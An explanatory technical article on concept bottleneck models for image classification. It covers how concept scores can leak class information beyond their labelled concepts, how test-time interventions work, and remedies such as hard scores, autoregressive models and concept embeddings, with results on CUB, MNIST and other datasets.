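# Separating concepts from irrelevant image features in concept bottleneck models

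## Concept bottleneck models and the information they are not meant to carry

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that classifies an image in two steps. It first estimates how likely the image is to show each property on a fixed list, such as "red wing" or "curved beak". These properties, called concepts, are ones that people have named and labelled in the training data. The model then predicts the class, such as the species of a bird, from those estimates alone. A person can therefore look at the estimates to see what the prediction is based on, and can change any that are wrong.

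The idea goes back at least to 2009, when Kumar and colleagues used it to recognise faces and Lampert and colleagues used it to identify animals. Networks trained to predict the class directly from pixels soon became more accurate than those systems. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a simple method that resizes one layer of an ordinary image classifier to have exactly one unit per concept, and adds a training penalty that ties each unit to its concept. The penalty makes each unit good at predicting its concept but does not prevent it from encoding other information, so the value of a unit meant to represent "red wing" can also vary with the bird's species, the colour of its head or the trees behind it.

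### One bird, from pixels to species

The usual test dataset for these models is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers marked the photographs for 312 attributes of colour, shape and pattern, with one worker per annotation. The marks were noisy, since some workers saw a red belly where others saw a rufous one, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow counts as black-winged. They then dropped the attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112 concepts. Every photograph of a species now has the same concept labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) that these labels match the original marks on only about 82% of image–concept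 pairs.

The model scales a photograph of a black-billed cuckoo to 299 by 299 pixels and passes it through Inception-v3, a standard image network whose last layer has been changed to have 112 outputs. Each output is a real number called a logit, which the function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) turns into a probability, the concept score. A logit of 2.2 for "brown wing" becomes a score of 0.90, and a logit of −3 for "red wing" becomes 0.05. This half of the model is called the concept encoder, written g.

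The other half is the label predictor, f. On CUB it is a single linear layer. For each of the 200 species, it multiplies the 112 concept values by 112 learned weights and adds up the results. The model predicts the species with the highest total. A high value for "brown wing" raises the total for a cuckoo and lowers it for a blue jay. The whole model is f(g(x)), where x is the image.

Training uses two losses. The concept loss compares each concept score with its label by cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A score of 0.9 for a concept that is present costs 0.11, and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30. The task loss does the same for the species. Koh and colleagues combined the two losses in three ways:

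- *Independent* training fits the two halves separately. The label predictor learns from the true concept labels, all 0s and 1s, and meets the encoder's output only at test time.
- *Sequential* training fits the concept encoder first and then trains the label predictor on what the encoder outputs.
- *Joint* training fits both halves at once by minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. Here a wrong species prediction also changes the concept encoder. As λ approaches zero the model turns into an ordinary classifier; as λ grows it approaches the sequential model.

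| Training on CUB | Label predictor learns from | Task loss reaches concept encoder | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concept labels | no | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | predicted concepts | no | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint (λ = 0.01) | predicted concepts | yes | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary classifier | no concepts | – | 17.5% | – |

Joint training closes most of the gap to the ordinary classifier, and its concept accuracy is no worse. Koh and colleagues took this as a sign that accuracy and interpretable concepts need not compete. But joint training gains four points of species accuracy, and the 0.3-point difference in concept accuracy seems too small to explain that. The label predictor receives logits, which can take any value, and two birds with the same concept labels can have quite different logits.

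### Interventions

The main attraction of the design is that a person can intervene at test time by replacing a predicted concept with its true value, after which the label predictor recomputes the class. Interventions are most useful where the concepts are easier to judge than the class. For example, many people can name the colour of a bird's wing, but few can tell 200 species apart.

Koh and colleagues tested interventions on bird images from CUB and on 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. For the X-rays, the model predicts an arthritis grade from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing. They simulated the expert by replacing predicted concept values with the true labels. Correcting only two of the ten concepts cut the root mean square error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On CUB, they corrected related concepts together,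 since a person looking at a wing would name its colour rather than answer yes or no for every colour.

An intervention can also supply knowledge that the model never had. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who already knows of a bone spur and enters it as a hint before the model processes the X-ray. Both uses of intervention change a number inside the model, which does not imply anything about cause and effect in the patient. Swelling, for example, may be a good concept for predicting arthritis even if it does not cause it.

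All this assumes that the number represents the concept and little else, and the experiments already gave some reason to doubt that. On CUB, the label predictors of the sequential and joint models take logits, but a concept such as a red wing has no "true" logit. Koh and colleagues therefore substituted the 95th percentile of the concept's logit over the training data if the concept was present, and the 5th if it was absent. Interventions helped the independently trained model more than the other two. When they trained a joint model on the X-rays with a very small λ, substituting the true concept values made its predictions slightly worse. That label predictor had adapted to information other than the concepts, and substituting the true values removed that information.

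### Nuisance features

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes an image as generated by two sets of factors, concepts and nuisances, which differ only in that someone has labelled the concepts. A nuisance feature is therefore anything in the image that the labelled concepts do not describe, and whether a feature counts as one depends on the list of labels. When Koh and colleagues cut CUB from 312 attributes to 112, a marking found in only nine species became a nuisance feature, although it may be the best clue in the picture for a birdwatcher.

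Some nuisance features predict the class and others do not. The exposure of the photograph and the bird's position in the frame reveal little about the species. If they get into a concept's representation, they mostly add noise, so the representation of "brown wing" varies from one photograph to the next. Unlabelled markings, body proportions and typical posture do predict the species. These are harder to keep out because encoding them lowers the task loss.

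The background can belong to either group. Marsh birds tend to stand in marshes, so the scenery helps identify them in ordinary photographs, but not when the bird is somewhere else. To test this, Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds by cutting the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another collection. They paired each species with one kind of scene for training and reshuffled the pairings for testing. An ordinary classifier got 62.7% of the test images wrong, while the three concept bottleneck models got between 48.2% and 49.6% wrong. Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to many species sharing each concept, so that "brown wing" appears against many kinds of scene in training and no single kind predicts it. Still, the concept bottleneck models' error is far above the 20% or so they get on ordinary CUB, and their concept error of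 about 7% is roughly double what it is there. In *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use background swaps for a more direct check, measuring how far a concept's representation moves when the background changes.

### Leakage, measured in bits

Researchers use mutual information to measure how much extra information a representation holds. The mutual information of two variables, I(A;B), is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If two bird species are equally common, the uncertainty about a random bird's species is 1 bit, the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Now suppose someone reports whether the bird's wing is red.

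- All of species A and none of species B have red wings: 0 bits of uncertainty remain, so I = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.
- Three quarters of A and one quarter of B have red wings: 0.81 bits remain, so I = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

In the second case, a concept encoder could give red-winged birds a score of 0.95 if they belong to species A and 0.85 if they belong to species B, and give all other birds 0.15 if they belong to A and 0.05 if they belong to B. Every score is correct when rounded to 0 or 1, so concept accuracy is 100%. Yet the unrounded score always identifies the species. It carries 1 bit of information about the class, while the true concept carries 0.19 bits, so the remaining 0.81 bits are leakage.

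Espinosa Zarlenga gives general definitions of two kinds of leakage. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ its representation in the model, Y the class, and I mutual information. *Task leakage* occurs when I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y), meaning that the representation of a concept is more informative about the class than the concept itself. *Inter-concept leakage* occurs when I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ), meaning that the representation of one concept is more informative about another concept than the first concept's true value is. Birds with black heads often have black backs too, so even a perfect score for "black head" carries some information about the back, and only information beyond that amount counts as leakage.

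Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use nearly the same pair of definitions, except that they compare two predicted concepts for inter-concept leakage. They regard task leakage as the main cause of problems. They find that inter-concept leakage is usually secondary, and it may even help the model, because the representations of neighbouring concepts can then compensate for a badly predicted one.

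*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage over all the concepts together, as I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information that the whole set of representations adds about the class when every true concept value is already known. This can give a different result from the concept-by-concept definition. Suppose the score for "red wing" also encodes the colour of the head, and head colour is itself a labelled concept that predicts the species. This counts as task leakage under the concept-by-concept definition but not under the joint one, because head colour is already among the known concepts.

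In an early experiment on this effect, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models on the knee X-rays with a single concept in the bottleneck, once for each of the ten concepts. They compared each model with an oracle, a predictor that received the true value of that concept. The oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 depending on the concept. The jointly trained model's error was between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts. Its single concept output must therefore contain information about the grade that the concept's true value does not. The independent and sequential models had errors much closer to the oracle's, which is consistent with their concept encoders never receiving the task loss.

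### When the concepts leave something out

A one-concept bottleneck is an extreme case of an incomplete concept set. A set is incomplete when I(Y;X|C) is above zero, which means that someone who knows all the true concept values could still learn more about the class by looking at the image X. In the example with two species, knowing "red wing" leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the species, so if the photograph determines the species, I(Y;X|C) is 0.81 bits. Makonnen and colleagues point out that concept bottleneck models rely on the tacit assumption that this quantity is zero, and that in real problems it often is not.

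Parisini and colleagues give a medical example in which a model predicts concepts such as tumour grade from a local biopsy and uses them to recommend cancer treatment. If the cancer has spread, the right treatment depends on facts about the whole body that none of those concepts describes. During training, the model can learn to encode signs of the spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade also removes this information, so the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the grade.

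Researchers can create incompleteness on purpose. CelebA is a collection of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. In the version that Cai and colleagues use, six attributes serve as concepts and each of their 64 possible combinations is a class, so the concepts fully determine the class. In a second version, the class depends on eight attributes, but the model gets labels for only six.

Incompleteness is a property of the data and the list of concepts, so it exists before anyone trains a model, while leakage is a property of a trained model. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), however, uses "task leakage" to mean incompleteness itself, I(Y;X|C) > 0. Because the model computes its representations from the image, they cannot add more information about the class, given the concepts, than the image does, so I(Y;Ĉ|C) ≤ I(Y;X|C). A complete set of concepts therefore makes leakage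 in the sense of Makonnen and colleagues impossible, although one concept can still leak into the representation of another.

### Wrong region, extra information, bypass

Leakage is often confused with two other faults. One is poor grounding, where a concept score responds to the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, and found that those for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. They conceded that saliency methods may not suit these models well. In a simpler test, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacked out parts of birds in CUB images and measured how much the concept scores changed. Hiding the part that a concept describes changed its score by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one photograph,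 they covered the tail and the prediction for tail colour stayed the same, because the model could infer it from the head and body.

Some concepts cannot be grounded in the image at all. Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), another common dataset, has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes, including diet. A photograph seldom shows what an animal eats, so the model has to score diet by recognising the animal or using some other indirect clue.

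Raman and colleagues insist that poor grounding and leakage are different phenomena, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) also lists them separately. Each can occur without the other. An encoder that infers tail colour from the head and rounds the result to 0 or 1 may output exactly the right labels, in which case its output contains no extra information. Conversely, a score computed only from the pixels of the wing can leak if it varies with a shade of red that only one species has.

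Poor grounding also makes interventions less reliable. Saralajew and colleagues describe a score for "curved beak" that tracks signs of the species elsewhere in the image. A label predictor trained on such scores learns to use them as evidence of the species. When a person inspects the beak and corrects the score, the effect on the prediction does not match what the person saw. This argument applies to sequential and joint training, where the label predictor learns from the encoder's output, whereas independent training fits it to the concept labels.

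The remaining fault is that the label predictor can bypass the concept scores and take information from somewhere else. Koh and colleagues suggested a side channel, a direct connection from image to class, as a way to cope with incomplete concepts. They also noted that someone who corrects "red wing" cannot then be sure of the effect, since the side channel may carry its own version of the wing's colour. Saralajew and colleagues also count it as a bypass when a model shows its user one score per concept but the label predictor works from a longer vector behind each score. Espinosa Zarlenga instead treats a side channel as another representation that can leak. The narrower use of "leakage", which excludes side channels, is more practical for anyone trying to repair a model, because the faults need different fixes. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the fine gradations that can hold extra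 information, but it does nothing about a side channel, and a rounded score for tail colour can still be based on the bird's head.

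## The digit-parity experiment: concept scores that carry the answer

Margeloiu and colleagues attributed the leakage in their knee X-ray experiment to joint training, but their figures only roughly fit this explanation. With a single concept in the bottleneck, the sequentially trained model had a lower error than the oracle, a predictor given the concept's true value, for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, and equalled it for the tenth. A model that has only an estimate of the concept should not outperform the oracle.

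Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested sequential training on a task with deliberately uninformative concepts. The model classifies images from MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, as odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Mahinpei and colleagues removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images and kept the numbers of odd and even digits equal. Both concepts are therefore false for every image, so a predictor given only their true values would have an expected accuracy of 50%.

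The concept encoder and the label predictor each had two hidden layers of 128 units. The label predictor classified 69% of the test images correctly, although the encoder had never received a parity label and its training labels were all 0.

Mahinpei and colleagues did not measure the 50%, but Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) did when they repeated the experiment in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*. They report that the missing digits were 3 and 4. Hard scores gave 50.5% and soft scores 67.3%. Their label predictor was a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives an image the majority class of the three training images with the most similar scores, so the result does not depend on how well a second network trains.

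Another version of the test included all ten digits. Here the concepts help somewhat, because they determine the parity of about a fifth of the images. Guessing gets half of the rest right, for an expected accuracy of about 60%. Hard scores reached 59.6% and soft scores 64.2%.

A useful concept score therefore does not show that the concept itself is useful. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from a predicted probability of "increased tremors". Even if that probability predicts the disease well, tremors and Parkinson's need not be strongly correlated in the data.

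### Distance from the boundary

The simplest concept encoder computes a logit ℓ = w·x + b, where x is the image as a list of numbers and w and b are learned. The logistic function then converts the logit into a concept score between 0 and 1. Images with ℓ = 0 form the decision boundary and get a score of 0.5. The further an image lies from the boundary, the further its logit is from zero, and the logistic function preserves the order of the logits. A logit of −4 gives a score of 0.018, and a logit of −1 gives 0.269. Both scores round to 0, meaning the concept is absent, but a label predictor that receives the unrounded scores can still distinguish the two images. If even digits tend to have logits near −4 and odd digits near −1, a cut-off at a score of 0.1 separates them.

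Lockhart and colleagues built small artificial datasets to isolate this effect. In one, the points form four clusters in a plane, and the concept is whether a point lies in the upper half. Each half contains one cluster of each class, so knowing the concept does not help predict the class. The table shows the scores at the cluster centres if the logit equals the height above the dividing line.

| Cluster centre | Concept | Class | Logit | Soft score | Hard score |
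|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |

The soft score differs for every cluster, and class accuracy was 85.6% with soft scores and 49.5% with hard ones. In another dataset, every point has the concept label 0, as in the parity experiment. The encoder places its boundary beyond all the points, but they still lie at different distances from it. Class accuracy on this dataset was 98.1% with soft scores and 47.4% with hard ones.

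The digit experiment gave a similar result. Mahinpei and colleagues computed the first principal component of the images, which is the direction in pixel space along which they vary most. An image's position along this direction alone predicts whether its digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. The outputs for "is a 4" and "is a 5" had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with that position. Each output therefore partly encoded a feature that happens to separate odd digits from even ones.

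How much extra information the concept scores carry also depends on the design of the network. On another artificial dataset, the true concepts predicted the class with 74.5% accuracy and the raw input features with 99.3%. With the same concepts and data, a sequential model reached 95.9% when the encoder passed on its outputs directly and 89.5% when it first applied the logistic function to them.

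### Random concepts

To rule out the possibility that "is a 4" works because it is related to the shapes of other digits, Mahinpei and colleagues replaced it with meaningless concepts. They took images of 0, 1, 6 and 7, drew a random flat boundary through the space of pixel values, and labelled each image by which side it fell on. They created up to 100 concepts this way, trained the encoder on these labels, and then trained a label predictor for parity. For comparison, they trained another label predictor on the concepts in hard form. The accuracies below are averages over ten runs.

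| Random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that received all 784 pixel values reached 99%, so with enough random concepts, the soft scores can nearly replace the image. One logit gives an image's position along one direction, a second logit along a different direction gives its position in a plane, and each further logit adds a dimension. The encoder doesn't need to be trained on the task, because the label predictor only has to learn the right combination of these measurements.

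Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a version of this for untrained encoders. They assume that an existing network turns each image into a list z of d features, and that the concept logits are Wz, where W is a matrix of random numbers with one row for each of k concepts. A label predictor with weights v on the logits exactly reproduces any given linear classifier with weights w on the features if Wᵀv = w. These are d equations in k unknowns, so with random W a solution almost always exists once k is at least d. With fewer concepts, the expected squared error is at most λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖², where λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. This bound falls linearly as concepts are added, so 250 random concepts on 500 features halve it. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that task accuracy is a poor measure of what a concept layer has learned unless one also limits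 how many concepts each decision uses.

The 78% in the hard column is far above chance and needs a separate explanation. Each random boundary cuts the space in two, so many boundaries cut it into small cells. The digit images occupy only a small part of the space, so the cell an image falls in gives considerable information about which digit it is. Mahinpei and colleagues took this as a warning that hard concepts can leak as well, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) repeats the warning. But if leakage means information beyond a concept's true value, a true value of 0 or 1 cannot leak, however meaningless the concept. The result is better read as a warning about long lists of concepts, which can identify an image even when each concept carries little information. On CUB, for instance, a complete list of hard values can identify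 the species.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) turns the irrelevant-concept test into a general leakage score. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. It then compares how well two simple classifiers predict the class from the first few concepts, one using the true concept labels and the other using the model's concept predictions. If the classifier using the predictions does better, the predictions contain information about the class that the true labels do not.

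### What joint training adds

In sequential training, leakage is a by-product. The encoder preserves distances because its outputs are continuous, and the label predictor uses any information those outputs carry. Joint training also rewards the encoder for putting the class into the concept scores. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate this with a classifier for cats and dogs whose concepts, "fur" and "tail", apply to both animals.

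Suppose the encoder gives both concepts a score of 0.95 in every picture. The concept loss is 0.10 per picture, and the task loss is 0.69 because the label predictor can do no better than chance. Now suppose the encoder lowers the "tail" score to 0.90 in pictures of cats and the "fur" score to 0.90 in pictures of dogs. The concept loss rises to 0.16, but the task loss can fall almost to zero because the difference between the two scores now identifies the animal. The total loss therefore falls even when the two losses have equal weight. With λ = 0.01, the value that Koh and colleagues used on CUB, the rise in concept loss adds only 0.0005 to the total. Concept accuracy does not change, since every score still rounds to 1.

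Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, also point out that joint training can turn a concept score into a code that can't be read as the encoder's confidence that the concept is present. A sequential encoder's score still reflects that confidence, at least after calibration, so a person can partly interpret it.

The incentive to encode extra information in concept scores is greatest when a concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent random numbers and defined the class by whether at least two were positive. The natural concepts are the signs of the three numbers, but the model received labels for only two. If those two signs agree, they determine the class; if they differ, the third sign does. The best possible accuracy from the two true concepts is therefore 75%, which a network trained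 on them reached. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%. Each of its two concept outputs also partly predicted the missing sign. Given one example where the third number was positive and one where it was negative, each output ranked them correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for an output that encoded only its own concept.

Mahinpei and colleagues added an extra, unlabelled unit that could hold the missing sign, but it did not do so consistently from one run to the next, and it sometimes held information about the two labelled concepts instead. Concept whitening, a method that forces the units to be uncorrelated, worked no better. A small network could still recover any of three digit concepts from any single unit's output with over 95% accuracy, because uncorrelated variables can contain a lot of information about each other.

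### Hard scores

Rounding the scores removes the distances from the boundary, and it brought accuracy back to chance in the repeated parity experiment. Almudévar and colleagues call rounding an "ad-hoc" bottleneck because it restricts what the label predictor receives without changing what the encoder learns.

Rounding also discards the encoder's uncertainty, which can be useful. Lockhart and colleagues constructed a dataset in which the concept is impossible to determine for one class and easy for the other. Hard scores gave 51.9% accuracy. The researchers then used Monte Carlo dropout, repeatedly switching off random units of the encoder at prediction time, rounding each output and averaging the results. Accuracy rose to 95.2% on this dataset but stayed at 50.2% on the parity task. Lockhart and colleagues regard this as uncertainty without leakage. Under the strict definition it is still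 leakage, because the averaged score predicts the class and the concept's true value does not. Whether that matters depends on whether the user reads the score as a fact about the image or as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

Mahinpei and colleagues still saw a use for soft scores, because a gap between soft and hard accuracy can reveal a poor list of concepts. In one of their examples, "is a small apple" and "is an acidic grapefruit" predict which fruit will sell, while the broader concepts "is an apple" and "is a grapefruit" do not. An expert who sees the gap could look for more specific concepts like these.

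### The autoregressive model

Havasi and colleagues kept the hard scores and tried to recover the accuracy lost by using them. They trained the two parts independently. At test time, the model drew each concept as 0 or 1 with the probability given by its score, rather than rounding the score, and averaged the class predictions over 200 such draws.

They identify two weaknesses in this design: the concept set is incomplete, and the encoder predicts each concept separately. If an image could show either "fur" or "scales" and the encoder gives each a score of 0.5, half of the draws will include both or neither. Their autoregressive model instead predicts the concepts in a fixed order, each from the image and all the concepts already drawn, so after drawing "fur" it can give "scales" a very low probability.

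An intervention must then affect the whole chain. The model draws lists of concepts with the corrected ones held fixed, and weights each list by how probable the corrections are given the concepts drawn before them. Lists that make the corrections improbable get little weight, so correcting a late concept also changes the earlier ones.

Havasi and colleagues compared the models on CUB and on hospital records, where the class is an early-warning score from 0 to 15 and the 22 concepts include "severe fever". Their measure of concept accuracy is much stricter than the usual average because it counts an example as correct only if every concept is right.

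| Model | CUB: all concepts | CUB: species | Hospital: all concepts | Hospital: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% | 38.7% | 47.6% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

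The joint model with λ = 0.01 almost never predicts all 112 bird concepts correctly, yet it identifies the species correctly 82% of the time. The autoregressive model's task accuracy is within a percentage point of that, and it predicts the concepts far more accurately. It also responds best to interventions, while the sequential and joint soft models still make mistakes after every concept is corrected.

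Leakage does not explain the whole gap on CUB. The independent soft model and the plain hard model train their encoders on the same concept loss, so leakage cannot explain why one gets 48% and the other 68%. Havasi and colleagues trained the soft models for 60 passes through the data and the hard model for 150, and gave the hard model a larger label predictor. On the hospital records, both encoders get 38.7%.

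The chain is also slow. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) found that the autoregressive model took about 15 times as long as a plain hard model to make predictions. Interventions worked better in the autoregressive model than in the plain one, but it did not fully capture how the concepts depend on one another. It also takes too much computation to train jointly. Their model keeps the hard scores but replaces the chain with a single normal distribution over all the logits, so correcting one concept updates the related ones in one step.

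### The price of an incomplete list

Both datasets in that comparison have complete concept sets. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to hard models when most concepts are missing.

| Dataset | Concepts | Hard model | Ordinary classifier | Linear classifier on true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 112 | 69.6% | 68.6% | 100% |
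| CUB | 22 | 47.9% | 64.8% | 84.9% |
| AwA2 | 85 | 92.3% | 92.9% | 100% |
| AwA2 | 9 | 68.2% | 92.5% | 76.2% |

The hard model loses more than 20 points on each dataset, but for different reasons. On AwA2, a linear classifier given the true values of all nine concepts reaches only 76%, so the ordinary classifier's 92.5% must depend largely on information outside the list. On CUB, the true values of the 22 concepts would be enough for 85%. Most of the hard model's shortfall on CUB comes from mistakes in predicting the concepts, and a short list has fewer other concepts to compensate for each mistake. The stochastic model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues was barely better on the short lists, with 49.0% and 68.4%, so modelling the links between concepts does not make up for the missing ones.

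Hard models need many interventions to make up their lost accuracy. In the tests of *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), they started with much lower accuracy than models that only penalise extra information, improved slowly over the first few corrections, and reached high accuracy only after the user had corrected a large share of the concepts.

To handle incomplete concept lists, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unlabelled binary units. With 100 of these units on CUB, the hard model matched the soft joint one. Ragkousis and Parbhoo object that the contents of such units are hard to interpret and may overlap with the labelled concepts. They prefer to use soft scores only where hard ones are insufficient. They train a decision tree on the true concept labels, then check whether the soft scores of the concepts already used can split each group of examples that the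 tree cannot divide further. Any such split shows where the model relies on leakage, and the resulting drop in uncertainty about the class estimates how much.

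## Concept embedding models: a vector for each concept

Unlabelled units can make up for a short list of concepts, but a person cannot inspect or correct those units. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) adds the extra capacity to each concept instead. For each image, the model gives a concept such as "red wing" a vector, called its concept embedding, as well as the usual score between 0 and 1. The label predictor uses these vectors rather than the scores shown to the user.

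### From image to embedding

An image network, ResNet-34 in the experiments on photographs, first converts the picture into a list of features, h. For each concept, the model then computes two vectors from h:

c⁺ = a(W⁺h + b⁺)

c⁻ = a(W⁻h + b⁻)

Each concept has its own weights W and b. The function a keeps positive numbers as they are and shrinks negative ones. The vector c⁺ represents the concept as present, and c⁻ represents it as absent. The model computes both vectors for every image.

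A scoring function joins the two vectors end to end and turns them into the concept score, p = σ(Wₛ[c⁺, c⁻] + bₛ). All concepts share the weights Wₛ and bₛ, which keeps the model small but also requires it to encode the presence of "red wing" and "curved beak" along the same direction of the joined vector.

The concept embedding is a mixture of the two vectors, with the score as the weight:

c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

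If p = 0.9, c⁺ = (2, 0) and c⁻ = (0, 1), then c = 0.9 × (2, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (1.8, 0.1).

On CUB each vector has 16 numbers, so the label predictor, a single linear layer, receives 112 × 16 = 1,792 numbers. The list h also has 16 numbers, so the vector for any one concept could hold everything the model records about the image. The concept loss depends on c⁺ and c⁻ only through p, a single number computed from their 32 numbers. The two vectors can therefore vary in many ways without changing p, and joint training can use all of these variations to reduce the task loss.

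### What an intervention leaves in place

To intervene, the user sets p to 1 to select c⁺ or to 0 to select c⁻. Suppose two photographs show birds with red wings, but the model recognises the red wing in only one.

| Photograph | c⁺ | c⁻ | p | Embedding before | Embedding after p is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.9 | (1.8, 0.1) | (2, 0) |
| B | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | 0.2 | (0.2, 1.2) | (1, 2) |

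In a model with soft scores, the same intervention would replace both values with 1, and the label predictor could no longer use this concept to tell the photographs apart. Here the corrected embeddings still differ. If c⁺ is near (2, 0) for one red-winged species and near (1, 2) for another, leakage remains after the score is corrected, because the label predictor can identify the species from the embedding even though the concept's true value is the same for both.

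The extra information in a concept's embedding can help when the concept set is incomplete. For example, after a doctor corrects a tumour grade, the embedding can still contain signs that the cancer has spread.

Embeddings trained on CUB contain information of this kind. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues projected the vectors for "white wings" onto a plane and found one cluster of birds with white wings and one of birds without. Each cluster contained smaller groups, and a bird's nearest neighbours tended to belong to its own species. The researchers took this as a sign that the embedding had learned a meaningful hierarchy. The pattern also fits the definition of task leakage, since vectors in which white-winged birds are grouped by species contain more information about the class than the concept "white wings" does.

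### Random interventions during training

RandInt, a training procedure from the same paper, simulates interventions. For each concept, it has a 0.25 probability of replacing p with the true label. When it replaces p with a label of 1, the mixture becomes c⁺ alone, so the task loss adjusts the weights that produce c⁺ but not those that produce c⁻. The concept loss still adjusts both. In tests on CUB, a higher probability of replacement slightly lowered accuracy without interventions but raised it with them, and the benefit levelled off at around 0.25.

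RandInt seemed to harm models with one number per concept on CelebA, where the concept set is incomplete, and helped them only slightly on CUB. Replacing a soft score with its label deletes any other information in the score, so the label predictor learns to rely less on that information. In a concept embedding, c⁺ keeps its image-specific content, and RandInt trains the label predictor to use that content in the form an intervention produces. This makes interventions more effective without discouraging leakage.

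On both datasets, correcting randomly chosen concepts raised the embedding model's accuracy considerably but barely changed that of hybrid models, which place unlabelled units beside the soft scores. *Concept Embedding Models* also reports that when corrections were deliberately wrong, hard and soft models quickly lost accuracy, while the embedding model tolerated a few errors. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that even the wrong vector carries information about the class. This limits the effect of a user's mistake, but it also means that the class prediction depends less on the user's answer than one would assume from the displayed concept scores.

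### Accuracy with complete and incomplete concepts

The 2022 experiments covered small artificial datasets as well as photographs. In XOR, each example is a point in a square. The two concepts are whether each coordinate is above 0.5, and the class is whether exactly one of them is. In Dot, each example encodes two random arrows. The concepts describe each arrow's direction relative to a fixed line, and the class is whether the arrows point roughly the same way. The concepts alone do not determine this class. The table gives task accuracy.

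| Model | XOR | Dot | CUB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 99.3% | 97.6% | 73.4% | 26.8% |
| Hard scores | 51.3% | 48.0% | 67.1% | 24.2% |
| Soft scores | 51.4% | 48.2% | 73.0% | 25.1% |
| Hybrid | 99.2% | 96.7% | 70.7% | 30.2% |
| Concept embeddings | 99.2% | 97.1% | 77.1% | 30.6% |

The embedding model matched or beat the ordinary classifier, within the margin of error, in every comparison, and all the concept-based models had similar concept accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues concluded that a model could now be interpretable without losing accuracy.

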